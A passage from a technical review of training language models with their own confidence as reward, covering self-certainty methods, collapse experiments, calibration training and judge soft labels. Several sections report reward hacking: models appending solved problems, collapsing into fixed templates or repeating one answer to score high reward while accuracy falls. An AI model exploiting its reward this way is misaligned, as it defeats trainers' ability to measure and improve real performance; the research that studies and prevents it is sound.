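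Much of the smallest model's improvement came from learning to reply in the expected form. Before training, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 0.2% on GSM8K's grade-school math problems because it answered chat-style prompts with repetitive nonsense. After training, it scored 71.1%.

These runs were short. The two smallest models trained for only 58 steps, about one pass through the problems. Even so, Qwen2.5-3B scored slightly higher after ten steps of Intuitor (61.8% on MATH and 81.1% on GSM8K) than at the end (61.2% and 79.2%). When the reward came from checking answers instead, its MATH accuracy kept rising, from 59.6% at step ten to 63.6% at the end.

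### Frozen scorers and other confidence scores

Scoring every answer with a frozen copy of the original model did not close the loophole when Zhao and colleagues tried it. Around step 100, the model in training began appending a second, already solved problem to each answer, which raised the average certainty. Answers became much longer and accuracy collapsed. This did not happen in the same experiment when the current model did the scoring, and Zhao and colleagues concluded that scoring with the current model prevents such exploitation. Longer runs by other researchers later showed that it does not always do so.

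Other confidence scores failed sooner, in ways that match their biases when used for ranking. Rewarding the total log-probability of an answer quickly made answers shorter, while rewarding the average log-probability made them too long. Rewarding low entropy, another measure of how concentrated the token probabilities are, made Qwen2.5-1.5B repeat a single character regardless of the prompt.

Intuitor was also sensitive to its settings. The original settings failed almost immediately on Qwen2.5-7B, which tended to solve the given problem and then start an unrelated one. Zhao and colleagues got the results in the table by simplifying the prompt, lowering the learning rate and sampling more solutions per problem.

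Self-certainty may work best as a short first stage before training on checked answers. Qwen2.5-3B scored 67.2% on MATH after one pass of Intuitor followed by one pass with checked answers, compared with 64.4% after two passes with checked answers. Averaging the advantages from the two rewards at every step gave 63.2%.

### Do the gains last?

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained five models on the same MATH problems with three rewards: self-certainty, low token entropy and average log-probability. They argue in *No Free Lunch* that all three mainly teach a model to be less uncertain.

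Their proof for self-certainty treats the model as a table with one adjustable number for each token in each context. An update along the slope of the score then changes the number for token *j* by:

$$\Delta\theta_j = \eta\left(p_j - \frac{1}{V}\right)$$

Here η is the learning rate, *p*_j is the token's current probability and *V* is the size of the vocabulary. Tokens with above-average probability become more likely, the rest become less likely, and entropy falls, regardless of which tokens lead to a right answer. The proof covers direct training on the score, not the GRPO update that Intuitor uses, so it does not by itself show that entropy falls under Intuitor. But entropy also fell steadily in the training runs, which did use GRPO.

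The next table shows accuracy on the 500 MATH problems during training with self-certainty.

| Model | Step 0 | Step 20 | Step 40 | Step 60 | Step 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 52.4 | 58.3 | 52.6 | 49.6 | 45.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 58.7 | 62.1 | 57.1 | 56.3 | 53.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 59.1 | 57.1 | 52.2 | 51.8 | 52.2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Math | 53.2 | 63.0 | 64.6 | 65.6 | 67.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 63.6 | 62.1 | 59.1 | 53.4 | 49.6 |

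Four of the five models ended below where they started. Only the one with extensive earlier training in mathematics kept improving.

Zhang and colleagues also checked what the early gain for Qwen2.5-3B consisted of. Before training, it reached 291 right answers, but 31 of them were not in the required format and earned no credit. By step 20, it reached 289 right answers and formatted all but one correctly. The whole gain came from formatting. By step 40, the number of right answers had dropped to 261. (The paper's text gives 235, which appears to be the count of wrong answers.)

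Zhang and colleagues attribute the later decline to overconfidence. Words such as "wait", "but" and "check", which often begin a correction, became rarer in all the models they measured. In one example, Qwen3-1.7B was given a polynomial division problem. Before this training, it found the right remainder but kept rechecking its answer until it ran out of space. After 80 steps of training to lower token entropy, it wrote a short solution, added up the terms wrongly and did not check the sum.

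Reducing unnecessary hesitation can help when answer length is limited. Training for low token entropy raised Qwen3-4B's score on MATH from 59.1% to 78.8% after 80 steps, with answers limited to 3,072 tokens. On AIME 2025, where the limit was 20,480 tokens, the same model's score fell from 50.0% to 30.8%. This suggests much of the MATH gain came from finishing within the token limit, although AIME is also harder, and each of its problems moved the score by almost four points.

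### Which models gain?

Zhang and colleagues propose that rewarding confidence helps a model only if its entropy is high to begin with. To test this, they blended the parameters of Qwen2.5-3B with those of its instruction-tuned version and trained the blends with self-certainty as the reward. Blends containing up to 15% of the instruction-tuned model had starting entropies of 0.49 or more and improved clearly. The 20% blend had a starting entropy of 0.44 and improved little or not at all.

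But blending in the instruction-tuned model also makes the resulting model better at following formats, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of low entropy from the effect of having less formatting left to learn. Instruction-tuned models can still improve, as Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct did by four points on MATH in Zhao and colleagues' short run.

### Collapse into templates

Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (*Two is better than one*, 2026) trained for longer and saw a much more severe failure. They ran Intuitor for up to 340 steps, almost six passes through the MATH problems. Accuracy peaked between steps 40 and 60 and then fell to nearly zero for the 1.5- and 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models. Zhao and colleagues had stopped their runs for these models at step 58, close to that peak.

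By step 60, Qwen2.5-1.5B's entropy had fallen from 2.4 to 0.08. Its answers shrank from about 990 tokens to about 100 and turned into fixed templates. A template is almost perfectly predictable, so it gets a high self-certainty score without solving the problem.

The 7-billion-parameter model collapsed completely by step 120, and Joarder and colleagues conclude that the failure gets worse as models become more capable. But the real reason may be their learning rate, which they kept from the smaller models. Zhao and colleagues had already reported that Intuitor failed on Qwen2.5-7B at this rate but not at a third of it.

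### Adding a vote on the answer

Rewarding agreement instead of self-certainty leads to a different collapse. Joarder and colleagues gave each solution a reward equal to the share of samples with the same final answer. This reward uses the same information as majority-vote preference pairs but is recomputed at every step. Qwen2.5-1.5B reached 75.0% on GSM8K by step 60, then dropped from 71.8% to zero between steps 120 and 140. Its solutions became long and disordered while their final answers converged, because the reward depended only on the final answers and not on the reasoning.

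Combining the two rewards closes some of these escape routes. A predictable text loses reward if its final answer disagrees with the others, and a rambling one loses reward even if its answer agrees. Joarder and colleagues standardized each reward separately within the group of samples, then averaged them:

$$A_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\hat{R}_{\text{vote}}(i) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\hat{R}_{\text{certainty}}(i)$$

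Without the separate standardization, self-certainty dominated the updates because its values vary over a wider range.

With the combined reward, GSM8K accuracy stayed between 65% and 73% through step 200, but fell from 56.6% to 1.1% between steps 240 and 260. The model eventually learned to produce a short template that always ends in the same answer, which scores well on both rewards.

Joarder and colleagues therefore added a restraint called KL-Cov. For every token in a batch, it computes:

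$$\text{Cov}_i = \big(\log \pi_\theta(y_i) - \overline{\log \pi_\theta}\big)\big(A_i - \bar{A}\big)$$

The bars mark averages over the batch. The value is high when a token is already probable and its solution has a high advantage. Making such a token even more probable reduces entropy the most. The value is also high when both factors are well below average. The method penalizes changes to the 2% of tokens with the highest values and trains the rest as usual.

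The table shows how much of its peak MATH accuracy each model kept at the end of training.

| Model (steps) | Checked answers | Self-certainty | Combined reward with KL-Cov |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B (340) | 94.9% | 0.0% | 92.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B (340) | 98.8% | 1.3% | 97.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B (240) | 96.6% | 0.0% | 97.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base (200) | 97.9% | 81.5% | 95.8% |

At step 160, the combined method with KL-Cov scored 51.6% on MATH for the smallest model and 62.4% for the 3-billion-parameter model, compared with 55.2% and 64.4% for training with checked answers. Each result is from one run, and the reward also included a small bonus for putting the answer in a box. Joarder and colleagues claim only that the method resists collapse over these lengths of training.

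### Selective Internal Feedback

A newer method, described in *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), keeps self-certainty as its only source of reward but uses it more cautiously. The paper starts from an example of Intuitor training between steps 30 and 80, when Qwen3-1.7B's average self-certainty rose from 55.03 to 61.54 while its accuracy on held-out problems fell from 73.43% to zero.

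They blame part of this on averaging, since a long stretch of near-certain tokens can hide doubtful ones. Their method, SIF, compares the whole spread of certainty in each answer:

1. It sets aside answers shorter than a minimum length, 550 tokens by default.
2. It sorts the token certainties in each remaining answer from highest to lowest and averages them in ten windows spread across that order.
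3. One answer beats another if it has the higher average in at least eight of the ten windows.
4. An answer gets a reward of 1 if it beats at least three quarters of the other eligible answers to the same problem, and 0 otherwise.
5. If all the eligible answers to a problem get the same reward, training skips that problem.

Skipping problems removes a weakness of Intuitor, which always picks winners, no matter how small the differences are. The minimum length also keeps 100-token templates from earning a reward.

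The next table gives average accuracy over 12 mathematics and science tests. The SIF figures come from the end of training. For the other methods, Lu and colleagues used the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy, and finding that checkpoint requires known answers.

| Model | Before | Intuitor | Majority vote | SIF | Checked answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 24.7 | 24.9 | 27.1 | 26.2 | 27.6 |
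| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 24.0 | 34.5 | 35.6 | 39.2 | 36.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 39.2 | 43.5 | 43.7 | 45.3 | 43.8 |

SIF beat Intuitor on all three models, and on the two Qwen models it also beat training on checked answers. A confidence score can't contain more information about correctness than the answer key, so SIF's lead over training on checked answers probably comes from differences in how the methods use their samples, or from training settings that suited SIF better.

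Simpler changes did not have the same effect. Giving a reward of 1 to the two most certain answers in each group raised Qwen3-1.7B's peak accuracy from 73.4% to 75.9%, but its final accuracy was 6.1%. Discarding answers at random didn't prevent collapse either. In another comparison, accuracy was 65.2% with the minimum length alone, 72.7% with the full method and 62.7% with Intuitor.

The share of right answers in SIF's training batches still fell, from 75.2% midway through training to 71.1% at the end. The answers SIF kept for training were only about two percentage points more accurate than the full batch, so most of its benefit probably came from avoiding harmful updates rather than finding many more right answers.

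### How training changes confidence

Training also changes how reliable a model's confidence is, even when the reward is correctness. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, trained Qwen3-4B in three ways on the same seven tasks. Supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to reproduce example answers, raised the model's average AUROC from 0.806 to 0.879 and cut its ECE from 0.163 to 0.034. GRPO and DPO both made its confidence less reliable.

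Suppose a model cannot tell apart a group of yes-or-no questions, and "yes" is right for 70% of them. Supervised fine-tuning minimizes its loss when the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.70, which is perfectly calibrated. Under reinforcement learning with one point for each right answer, a model that answers "yes" with probability *p* earns 0.7*p* + 0.3(1 − *p*) on average. This is highest at *p* = 1, so the reward pushes the model toward certainty, though a penalty for diverging from the reference model can limit this.

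DPO overshoots by an amount that depends on β. If "yes" is the preferred answer in 70% of the pairs and the reference model gives both answers a probability of 0.5, the loss is lowest when the odds of "yes" are (0.7/0.3)^(1/β). With β at 0.5, the probability of "yes" becomes 0.84, and with β at 0.1 it exceeds 0.999. Confidence labels would make this worse, because a model that cannot tell the questions apart would rank "yes" higher in every pair, and the loss would keep falling as the probability of "yes" approached 1.

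Xie and colleagues scored one answer per question, so their AUROCs do not show whether training harms the ranking of several answers to the same question. Li, Du and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing this in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same set of mathematics problems in three ways: supervised fine-tuning on a stronger model's correct solutions, reinforcement learning on checked answers, and on-policy distillation, in which the model writes its own solutions and a stronger model's token probabilities guide the corrections.

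Confidence was measured by how concentrated the token probabilities were. The first question was whether confidence before any reasoning predicted that the model's majority answer would be right. The second was whether, after the reasoning, a vote among the most confident 10% of solutions beat a vote among all of them. The figures average four tests.

| Training | AUROC before reasoning | Vote among all | Vote among top 10% |
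|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.594 | 46.2% | 46.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.526 | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.320 | 57.4% | 62.8% |
| On-policy distillation | 0.644 | 58.5% | 53.5% |

After reinforcement learning, the model's confidence before reasoning was misleading because it was higher on harder problems. Its confidence in finished solutions was more useful for choosing among them than after the other two kinds of training. Keeping only the solutions the model was most confident in raised accuracy after reinforcement learning but lowered it after the other two. The largest gain, from 29.3% to 40.7%, came on a 30-problem competition and amounts to three or four problems. The gain from 83.2% to 86.7% on the 500 MATH problems is firmer evidence.

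Xie et al. and Li et al. used different models and scores, so their results don't contradict each other. Confidence can be badly calibrated and still rank finished answers well. The ranking may even improve early in Intuitor training. Zhao et al. found that self-certainty separated right from wrong MATH answers better after a short Intuitor run than after training on checked answers, although they pooled answers to different problems.

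### Relabeling with an updated model

Training with DPO, then sampling new answers and labeling them with the updated model's confidence, is a slower version of the same loop. The pairs are fixed within a round, so the model can't earn a better label by changing how it writes, but both the answers and the scores change between rounds. The collapse experiments all used reinforcement learning, so they don't show how many rounds of DPO would be safe. But the second round already lowered accuracy for Phi-3's biographies and for Du and colleagues' mathematics model.

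The most direct way to check whether another round of training helped is to test the model on questions with known answers that were kept out of training. Rising confidence is not evidence of improvement. Shorter answers, falling entropy and repeated phrasing can give an earlier warning of collapse, although vote-only training collapsed with longer answers and higher entropy.

Fixed cutoffs also become unreliable as scores rise. In Lu and colleagues' example, a self-certainty cutoff of 58 would reject a typical answer at step 30, when most were right, and accept a typical one at step 80, when none were. Keeping a fixed share of the highest-scoring pairs avoids the effect of rising scores, but it doesn't fix a ranking that no longer places correct answers above wrong ones. After each round, the developer needs to measure again how well confidence separates right from wrong answers to the same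 question, because training can improve or worsen that separation.

Keeping old labels until there is good reason to replace them limits the damage from a bad round. The training system in *DE-Venus* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) collects evidence from the model's answers over time and changes a label only if that evidence passes a reliability rule. It also saves each new version of the dataset with a list of the changes, so a developer can undo a bad round. If the evidence comes only from the model's own answers, though, a mistake the model makes consistently can still pass the rule.

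## Can a model's confidence be improved before it is used for ranking?

Training can make a model's confidence a much better indicator of which questions the model can answer. There is far less evidence that training makes confidence better for ranking several answers to the same question, which is how it would be used to make preference pairs. Most of these training methods also require verified labels, which a developer could use to make preference pairs directly.

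### Better numbers or a better order?

Some methods correct the confidence values without improving the ranking. Xi and colleagues tried isotonic regression, which maps each confidence level to the accuracy observed around that level and never reverses the order of two scores. When fitted on TriviaQA, it cut Qwen3-14B's ECE on that dataset from 0.178 to 0.013 but left the AUROC at 0.825.

The order doesn't change, so the preference labels don't either, apart from any new ties. AUROC is therefore the better measure, although most studies report it only for a whole test rather than among answers to the same question.

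### Rewarding agreement among right answers

In *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026) compared their method, which trains agreement between samples, with two that train stated confidence. They trained three models on 10,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts, and tested them on new HotpotQA questions and three other sets of short factual questions.

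The first method, RLCR, rewards right answers and penalizes the squared gap between stated confidence and correctness. The second, from *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2026), uses a logarithmic penalty that grows steeply when a model is confident and wrong. The third, CSR, is Yu and colleagues' own. The table gives averages over the four tests.

| Model and measure | Before | RLCR | *Rewarding Doubt* | CSR |
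|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, ECE | 0.173 | 0.163 | 0.197 | 0.108 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AUROC | 0.747 | 0.702 | 0.777 | 0.834 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ECE | 0.259 | 0.199 | 0.122 | 0.111 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AUROC | 0.788 | 0.703 | 0.760 | 0.868 |
| Mistral-7B, ECE | 0.201 | 0.184 | 0.133 | 0.130 |
| Mistral-7B, AUROC | 0.743 | 0.675 | 0.802 | 0.805 |

RLCR lowered both ECE and AUROC on all three models, so confidence became better calibrated but worse at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones. *Rewarding Doubt* had mixed results, lowering AUROC only on Qwen and raising ECE on Llama. CSR improved both measures on every model.

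The table compares two kinds of confidence. The untrained models' confidence, like CSR's, is based on how much 16 sampled answers agree in meaning. It is 1 if all the samples mean the same thing and 0.5 if they split evenly between two meanings. RLCR and *Rewarding Doubt* instead use a number that the model states with a single answer. The table therefore shows that RLCR's stated confidence ranked questions less well than the untrained models' agreement did, but not whether RLCR made stated confidence worse.

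According to Yu and colleagues, RLCR moved the models toward giving nearly the same confidence every time, close to their average accuracy. This lowers ECE but does not rank the answers. Stated confidence also depended on wording, and answers with the same meaning got different numbers.

Rewarding correctness alone has another problem, because every wrong answer earns zero whether or not the other samples repeat it. A model can then learn to repeat one mistake, which looks as certain as a correct answer. CSR adds a term to prevent this. The reward for sample *j* is:

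$$r_j = z_j + \lambda\big[z_j a_j + (1-z_j)(1-a_j)\big]$$

Here *z*_j is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, *a*_j is the share of the other samples that agree with it, and λ rises from 0.8 to 1.2 during training. The reward is higher for a right answer when more samples agree with it, and for a wrong answer when fewer do. If five of eight samples are right and the other three repeat the same mistake, each wrong sample agrees with two of the other seven, so the term in brackets is 5/7, or about 0.71. If the three wrong answers all differed, the term would be 1.

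The correctness reward is still necessary. When Yu and colleagues trained Llama on the agreement term alone, its accuracy on HotpotQA fell from 19% to about 3%, because a model can also score well on that term by giving many different wrong answers.

CSR's AUROC measures one score per question, and a single score cannot rank several answers to the same question. But the training could also improve ordinary agreement labels. If wrong answers differ from one another and right ones match, a right answer that appears in only two of eight samples can still be the most common one. Yu and colleagues did not measure whether the training improves these labels, though they could easily have done so with the samples they already had.

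CSR needs a verified answer for every training question. Training raised AUROC on new tests in all nine combinations of model and test, but all of those tests used short factual answers.

### Training the order directly

*When to Trust LLMs* (2024) introduced a reward for giving higher confidence to better responses, but trained the responses at the same time. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *ORCE*, argue that this can harm accuracy, since the model cannot tell whether a reward is for the answer or for the confidence. They use separate models for the two:

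1. The answer model samples several answers to each question, and a program calculates the share that match the reference answer.
2. If at least half are right, the program pairs the question with one of the right answers. Otherwise it uses a wrong one.
3. The confidence model, already fine-tuned to predict these shares, reads the question and answer and writes several possible confidence values.
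4. Each value earns a reward equal to the change it makes in the Spearman correlation between stated confidence and the share of right answers, measured over a reference set of questions. (Spearman correlation is 1 if two rankings match exactly and −1 if one reverses the other.)
5. The values with the highest and lowest rewards become a preference pair for DPO.

For example, suppose the reference set has three questions that the answer model gets right in 20%, 50% and 90% of samples, with stated confidence of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.8. Accuracy and confidence rank the questions in the same order, so the rank correlation is 1. For a new question that the model gets right in 30% of samples, a confidence of 0.4 keeps the correlation at 1, while 0.9 lowers it to 0.4, so training would favor a confidence of 0.4 over 0.9.

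On MMLU, this raised Llama-3-8B's Spearman correlation from 0.034 to 0.477 and lowered its ECE from 0.170 to 0.025. The two measures need to be checked separately, because a method can have a low ECE and still have a low correlation. *ConfTuner* (2025), which trains stated confidence with a squared-error penalty, had the lowest ECE for Mistral on DROP, a reading test that involves counting and arithmetic. Its ECE was 0.021, but its correlation was only 0.081. ORCE had an ECE of 0.054 and a correlation of 0.578.

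ORCE's ranking reward added little to the ranking and surprisingly did more for calibration. When Li, Hu and colleagues replaced it with a reward for matching the share of right answers as closely as possible, the correlation on MMLU fell only from 0.477 to 0.469, while the calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.025 to 0.137. Ordinary fine-tuning on the shares had already reached a correlation of 0.433, so most of the improvement in ranking came from having a good target.

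ORCE needs reference answers to calculate the target. Confidence models trained on one set of logic questions, LogiQA 2.0, also did better on another, ReClor, where correlations rose from about 0.05 to between 0.39 and 0.63. A confidence model trained on Llama's answers also worked on answers from Qwen and Mistral. These results are good evidence of transfer between models, but weaker evidence of transfer between subjects, because LogiQA and ReClor test similar skills.

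The target is the main weakness for making preference pairs, because it describes how often the model gets a question right, not whether a particular answer is right. The training data also never include both a right and a wrong answer to the same question. Li, Hu and colleagues prove that a score reaches a perfect correlation only if it depends only on the question's success rate. Such a score would give every answer to a question the same confidence, so a developer would get only ties. A real confidence model may still learn something about individual answers, but the objective doesn't require it.

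### Confidence in each sentence

Long answers need more than one confidence score. In *LOVEC*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained models to write a confidence score from 0 to 10 after every sentence. GPT-4o checked each sentence against web search results and gave it a factuality score on the same scale.

For DPO, the preferred and rejected texts contain identical sentences, but the preferred text has the fact-checked scores and the rejected text has random scores that differ from them. Training therefore changes how the model scores a sentence without directly favoring one sentence over another. A second version of the training uses GRPO, with a reward that severely penalizes high confidence in false sentences.

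The next table shows results for Llama-3-8B on texts whose wording the researchers kept fixed. The models trained on other material, so the data in both tests is new to them. LUQ is an earlier method that measures agreement among sampled texts. The calibration error is a version of ECE for sentences that can be partly true.

| Method | Biographies: Spearman | Biographies: calibration error | PopQA: Spearman | PopQA: calibration error |
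|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for confidence | 0.108 | 0.253 | 0.183 | 0.221 |
| LUQ | 0.638 | 0.295 | 0.625 | 0.232 |
| Fine-tuning on checked scores | 0.560 | 0.258 | 0.527 | 0.259 |
| DPO | 0.656 | 0.073 | 0.631 | 0.017 |
| GRPO | 0.647 | 0.042 | 0.628 | 0.062 |

Training produced a much better ranking than simply asking for confidence, but only matched the ranking from sampling. Its clear advantages over LUQ were better calibration and a speed about 20 times faster. Combining the DPO model's scores with LUQ's raised the Spearman correlation by about 0.05 on average, so each set of scores contained some information that the other lacked.

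LoVeC needs reference texts, but not necessarily a stronger model to check sentences against them. When a frozen copy of Llama replaced GPT-4o as the checker for DPO, the results were slightly worse but still better than LUQ's.

A developer could average the sentence scores to rank several biographies of one person. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues found similar trends when they averaged scores over whole passages, but those passages were about different subjects, so their results do not show whether the method can choose between two biographies of the same person.

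### Distilling agreement into stated confidence

Distillation trains a model to state a confidence score after a single answer, similar to the score that repeated sampling would give. The two studies that follow both use verified labels, although distillation may seem not to need them.

In *Uncertainty Distillation*, Hager, Mueller and colleagues (2025) sampled 100 answers to each of 20,000 questions and calculated an agreement score for each distinct answer. They used known answers to calibrate the scores, converted them to five phrases from "very low confidence" to "very high confidence", and fine-tuned the model to add the right phrase to its answer. On MMLU, asking Llama-3.2-3B for its confidence gave an AUROC of 0.548 before training and 0.743 after. Ministral-8B's AUROC rose from 0.587 to 0.693. A method that compared the meanings of 20 samples reached 0.646 for Llama and 0.667 for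 Ministral.

Accuracy fell by 8.1 percentage points for Llama and 3.6 for Ministral. The results on questions about social situations followed the same pattern, with smaller losses. In each case, the training and test questions came from the same benchmark, so these experiments don't show whether the gains extend to new domains.

A developer who wants only a ranking may need fewer labels than this. Hager and colleagues used labels to calibrate the agreement scores with isotonic regression, which cannot reverse the scores' order, so skipping that step should do little harm to the ranking. But they also used labels to control how many wrong answers went into the training data. In addition, many answers would tie because there are only five confidence phrases.

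*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) reports a negative result from a pre-registered test, one whose plan and success criterion were published in advance. Gemma 3 4B answered each of 2,000 TriviaQA questions ten times. The training target was 5% confidence if none of the ten answers was right, 95% if all were, and in between otherwise. Cacioli calls this self-consistency, but it counts correct answers rather than matching ones, so it needs an answer key.

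To avoid training on wrong answers, the plan kept only the 1,107 questions where the model's most common answer was right. This removed nearly all the examples of low confidence, and the model learned to state high confidence almost every time. Its AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509 and its accuracy from 57.2% to 49.6%.

Cacioli then trained on all 2,000 questions, which was not in the original plan. AUROC rose to 0.774, while a control with shuffled targets scored 0.501, so the model had learned more than the format. On MMLU, which was not in the training data, AUROC rose from 0.535 to 0.616. But TriviaQA accuracy still fell by 7.5 points, and the new result needs replication.

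The successful version would also be a poor way to rank answers. It gave almost every answer a confidence of either 5% or 95%, so many comparisons would tie. On questions of medium difficulty, which give the most pairs with one right and one wrong answer, its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones less well than before training. This last result is uncertain because there were few such questions.

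### Matching stated confidence to token probability

*Direct Confidence Alignment* (Zhang, Mayowa and colleagues, 2025) uses DPO to train models to state confidence that matches their token probabilities, without verified labels. It asks models multiple-choice questions and compares each stated confidence with the probability the model gave the answer's letter. The rejected response is the model's original one, and the preferred response is a copy with the stated confidence replaced by that probability.

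This training raised the average rank correlation between the two kinds of confidence from 0.34 to 0.42 for Gemma-2-9B, including on two datasets outside the training data. But it lowered the correlation from 0.19 to 0.13 for Mistral-7B and from 0.28 to 0.23 for Llama-3.2-3B. For Mistral, the average gap between the two kinds of confidence grew from 23 to 49 percentage points. Gemma's scores were nearly all between 90% and 100% before training, and the researchers acknowledge that its improvement may partly reflect scores collapsing toward high values.

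The study measures whether the two kinds of confidence match, not whether either identifies right answers. Kumaran's results give some reason to prefer token probabilities on multiple-choice questions answered without reasoning. But a developer who can read those probabilities to train the model can also rank answers with them directly, and stated confidence that matched them perfectly would only produce the same ranking.

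### Learning from hidden states

Xi and colleagues trained models to state the confidence that a probe estimated from their hidden states. They sampled 20 answers with reasoning to each TriviaQA training question, replaced every stated confidence with the probe's score, and removed examples whose wording did not fit the new number. They then fine-tuned the base version of the model (before instruction and reasoning training) on 10,000 of the edited answers.

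This method depends on verified labels because the probe does, although the later fine-tuning doesn't use them. For comparison, Xi and colleagues also trained models to state either the agreement score, which needs no answer key, or the share of samples that were right, which needs one. The table shows averages over three factual tests outside the training data.

| Training target | Needs an answer key? | Qwen3-14B: ECE | Qwen3-14B: AUROC | Ministral-3-8B: ECE | Ministral-3-8B: AUROC |
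|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | No | 0.542 | 0.715 | 0.634 | 0.636 |
| Agreement score | No | 0.236 | 0.753 | 0.169 | 0.722 |
| Share of samples that were right | Yes | 0.227 | 0.747 | 0.251 | 0.734 |
| Probe score | Yes | 0.113 | 0.783 | 0.140 | 0.783 |
| Average probe score for the question | Yes | 0.099 | 0.785 | 0.089 | 0.789 |

Training on agreement scores improved both models' rankings on new tests without using known answers as targets. Training on the share of correct samples, which does use known answers, worked about as well, so the answers added almost nothing when used this way. Using them for the probe worked better. Xi and colleagues think this is because the probe's scores reflect information already in the model, while the share of correct samples also includes variation that the model can only memorize.

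Xi and colleagues tested *ConfTuner* only on Qwen and in a single run. It had a slightly higher ECE (0.125) than the probe method but a better AUROC (0.815), and it was the best method in their comparison at ordering answers across questions.

The ECE and AUROC scores in the table reveal little about how well confidence ranks answers to the same question. The training target in the last row gives every answer to a question the same confidence, so it contains no information about which answer is better. The model trained on it still had the lowest ECE and a slightly higher AUROC than the version with a separate score for each answer. This fits the earlier finding that Qwen's most confident answer was no more accurate than its majority answer, even after training on probe scores.

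### Where should a small verified set go?

None of these studies tests whether the same verified labels are more useful for improving confidence or for making preference pairs directly. Self-Knowledge Tuning comes closest because it used verified labels to improve P(True) before ranking, but it did not include a comparison with pairs made directly from those labels.

A rough calculation shows what the choice depends on. Suppose *n* pairs each contain one right and one wrong answer, and confidence labels a share *a* of them correctly. If the errors are random and all pairs have similar influence, the pairs are worth about as much as this many verified ones:

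$$n_{\text{verified}} \approx n\,(2a-1)^2$$

Each reversed pair cancels a correct one, so *n* pairs with label accuracy *a* give a signal proportional to *n*(2*a* − 1), while the random variation among pairs grows with the square root of *n*. Matching one verified pair therefore takes 25 confidence-labelled pairs at 60% accuracy, about 11 at 65%, and about 6 at 70%.

Improving confidence is therefore most worthwhile when verified answers are scarce and unlabelled questions are plentiful. Raising *a* from 60% to 70% within questions would make every confidence-labelled pair four times as valuable. But improving ECE, or the ability to tell easy questions from hard ones, might not change *a*. The formula also overstates the value of confidence labels, because it leaves out errors that share a bias and pairs where both answers are right or both are wrong.

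Training a probe requires marking sampled answers as right or wrong. A developer can also use those marks to make verified preference pairs, by matching a right answer with a wrong one to the same question. In Xi and colleagues' TriviaQA test, about 27% of questions had both right and wrong answers among Qwen's ten samples. At that rate, 10,000 labelled questions would give verified pairs for about 2,700 of them. The probe could then label pairs for other questions.

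Combining verified labels with confidence-based labels seems worthwhile. In the SCPO experiment on mathematics, adding agreement labels for newly written problems raised single-answer accuracy by 0.2 to 3.0 points over verified labels alone. Because the experiment used ordinary agreement scores, it supports making pairs from verified labels first and then using confidence, even untrained, for the remaining questions.

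## When a model judges which answer is better, does its confidence show which labels to trust?

A judge model's confidence in a comparison helps a developer find the more reliable labels, and training on those labels can work better than training on all of them. But confidence does not expose errors the judge makes consistently, such as favoring answers in a familiar style.

The scores in earlier sections measure how confident a model is in a single answer. This section is about how confident a judge is that one answer is better than another. That confidence can be high even when both answers are wrong, and low when both are excellent.

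### How to read a judge's confidence

The most direct way is to show the judge both answers, labeled A and B, and ask which is better. The developer takes the probabilities of the two letters and rescales them to add up to 1:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{p_A}{p_A + p_B}$$

A value of 0.5 means that the judge is undecided, and values near 0 or 1 mean that it is confident.

Another way, which is P(True) with a broader question, is to ask the model about each answer separately, for example whether the code is correct. The answer with the higher probability of "Yes" becomes the preferred one, and the gap between the two probabilities indicates how clear the choice was.

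A reward model gives each answer a numerical reward. The Bradley-Terry model turns the margin between two rewards into the probability that the first answer is better, σ(*r*₁ − *r*₂), so a larger margin means more confidence.

In direct comparison, judges often favor an answer because of its position, a problem the other two methods avoid. Suppose the evidence for the better answer is worth 0.4 in log-odds, and the judge adds 1 to the log-odds of whichever answer comes first. The better answer then gets a probability of 0.80 when it comes first and 0.35 when it comes second. Averaging the log-odds from both orders cancels the position effect and gives a probability of 0.60, but requires a second call.

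### Soft labels

Training on a judge's probabilities goes back at least to *Constitutional AI* (2022), in which Bai, Kadavath and colleagues trained an assistant to be harmless without human labels for harmlessness. The assistant wrote two replies to each prompt. A second model, the judge, read them with one of 16 written principles, such as a request to choose the less harmful reply, and the probabilities it gave for choosing each reply became the label. This produced 182,831 comparisons, which Bai and colleagues combined with 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness to train a reward model.

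A label of this kind is called soft, because it can take any value from 0 to 1. A hard label only names the winner. If *q* is the judge's probability for answer A and Δ is the reward model's score for A minus its score for B, the usual loss is:

$$\ell = -q \log \sigma(\Delta) - (1-q)\log \sigma(-\Delta)$$

The loss is lowest when σ(Δ) equals *q*, so the label sets the target gap between the two rewards. A label of 0.5 trains the reward model to score the answers equally, while the target gap is about 0.41 for a label of 0.6 and about 4.6 for 0.99. With a hard label of 1, a wider gap always lowers the loss, even if the judge could barely choose between the answers.

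Bai and colleagues report that soft labels gave much better results than hard ones, though they describe the comparison only qualitatively. They attribute the difference to the judge's fairly good calibration.

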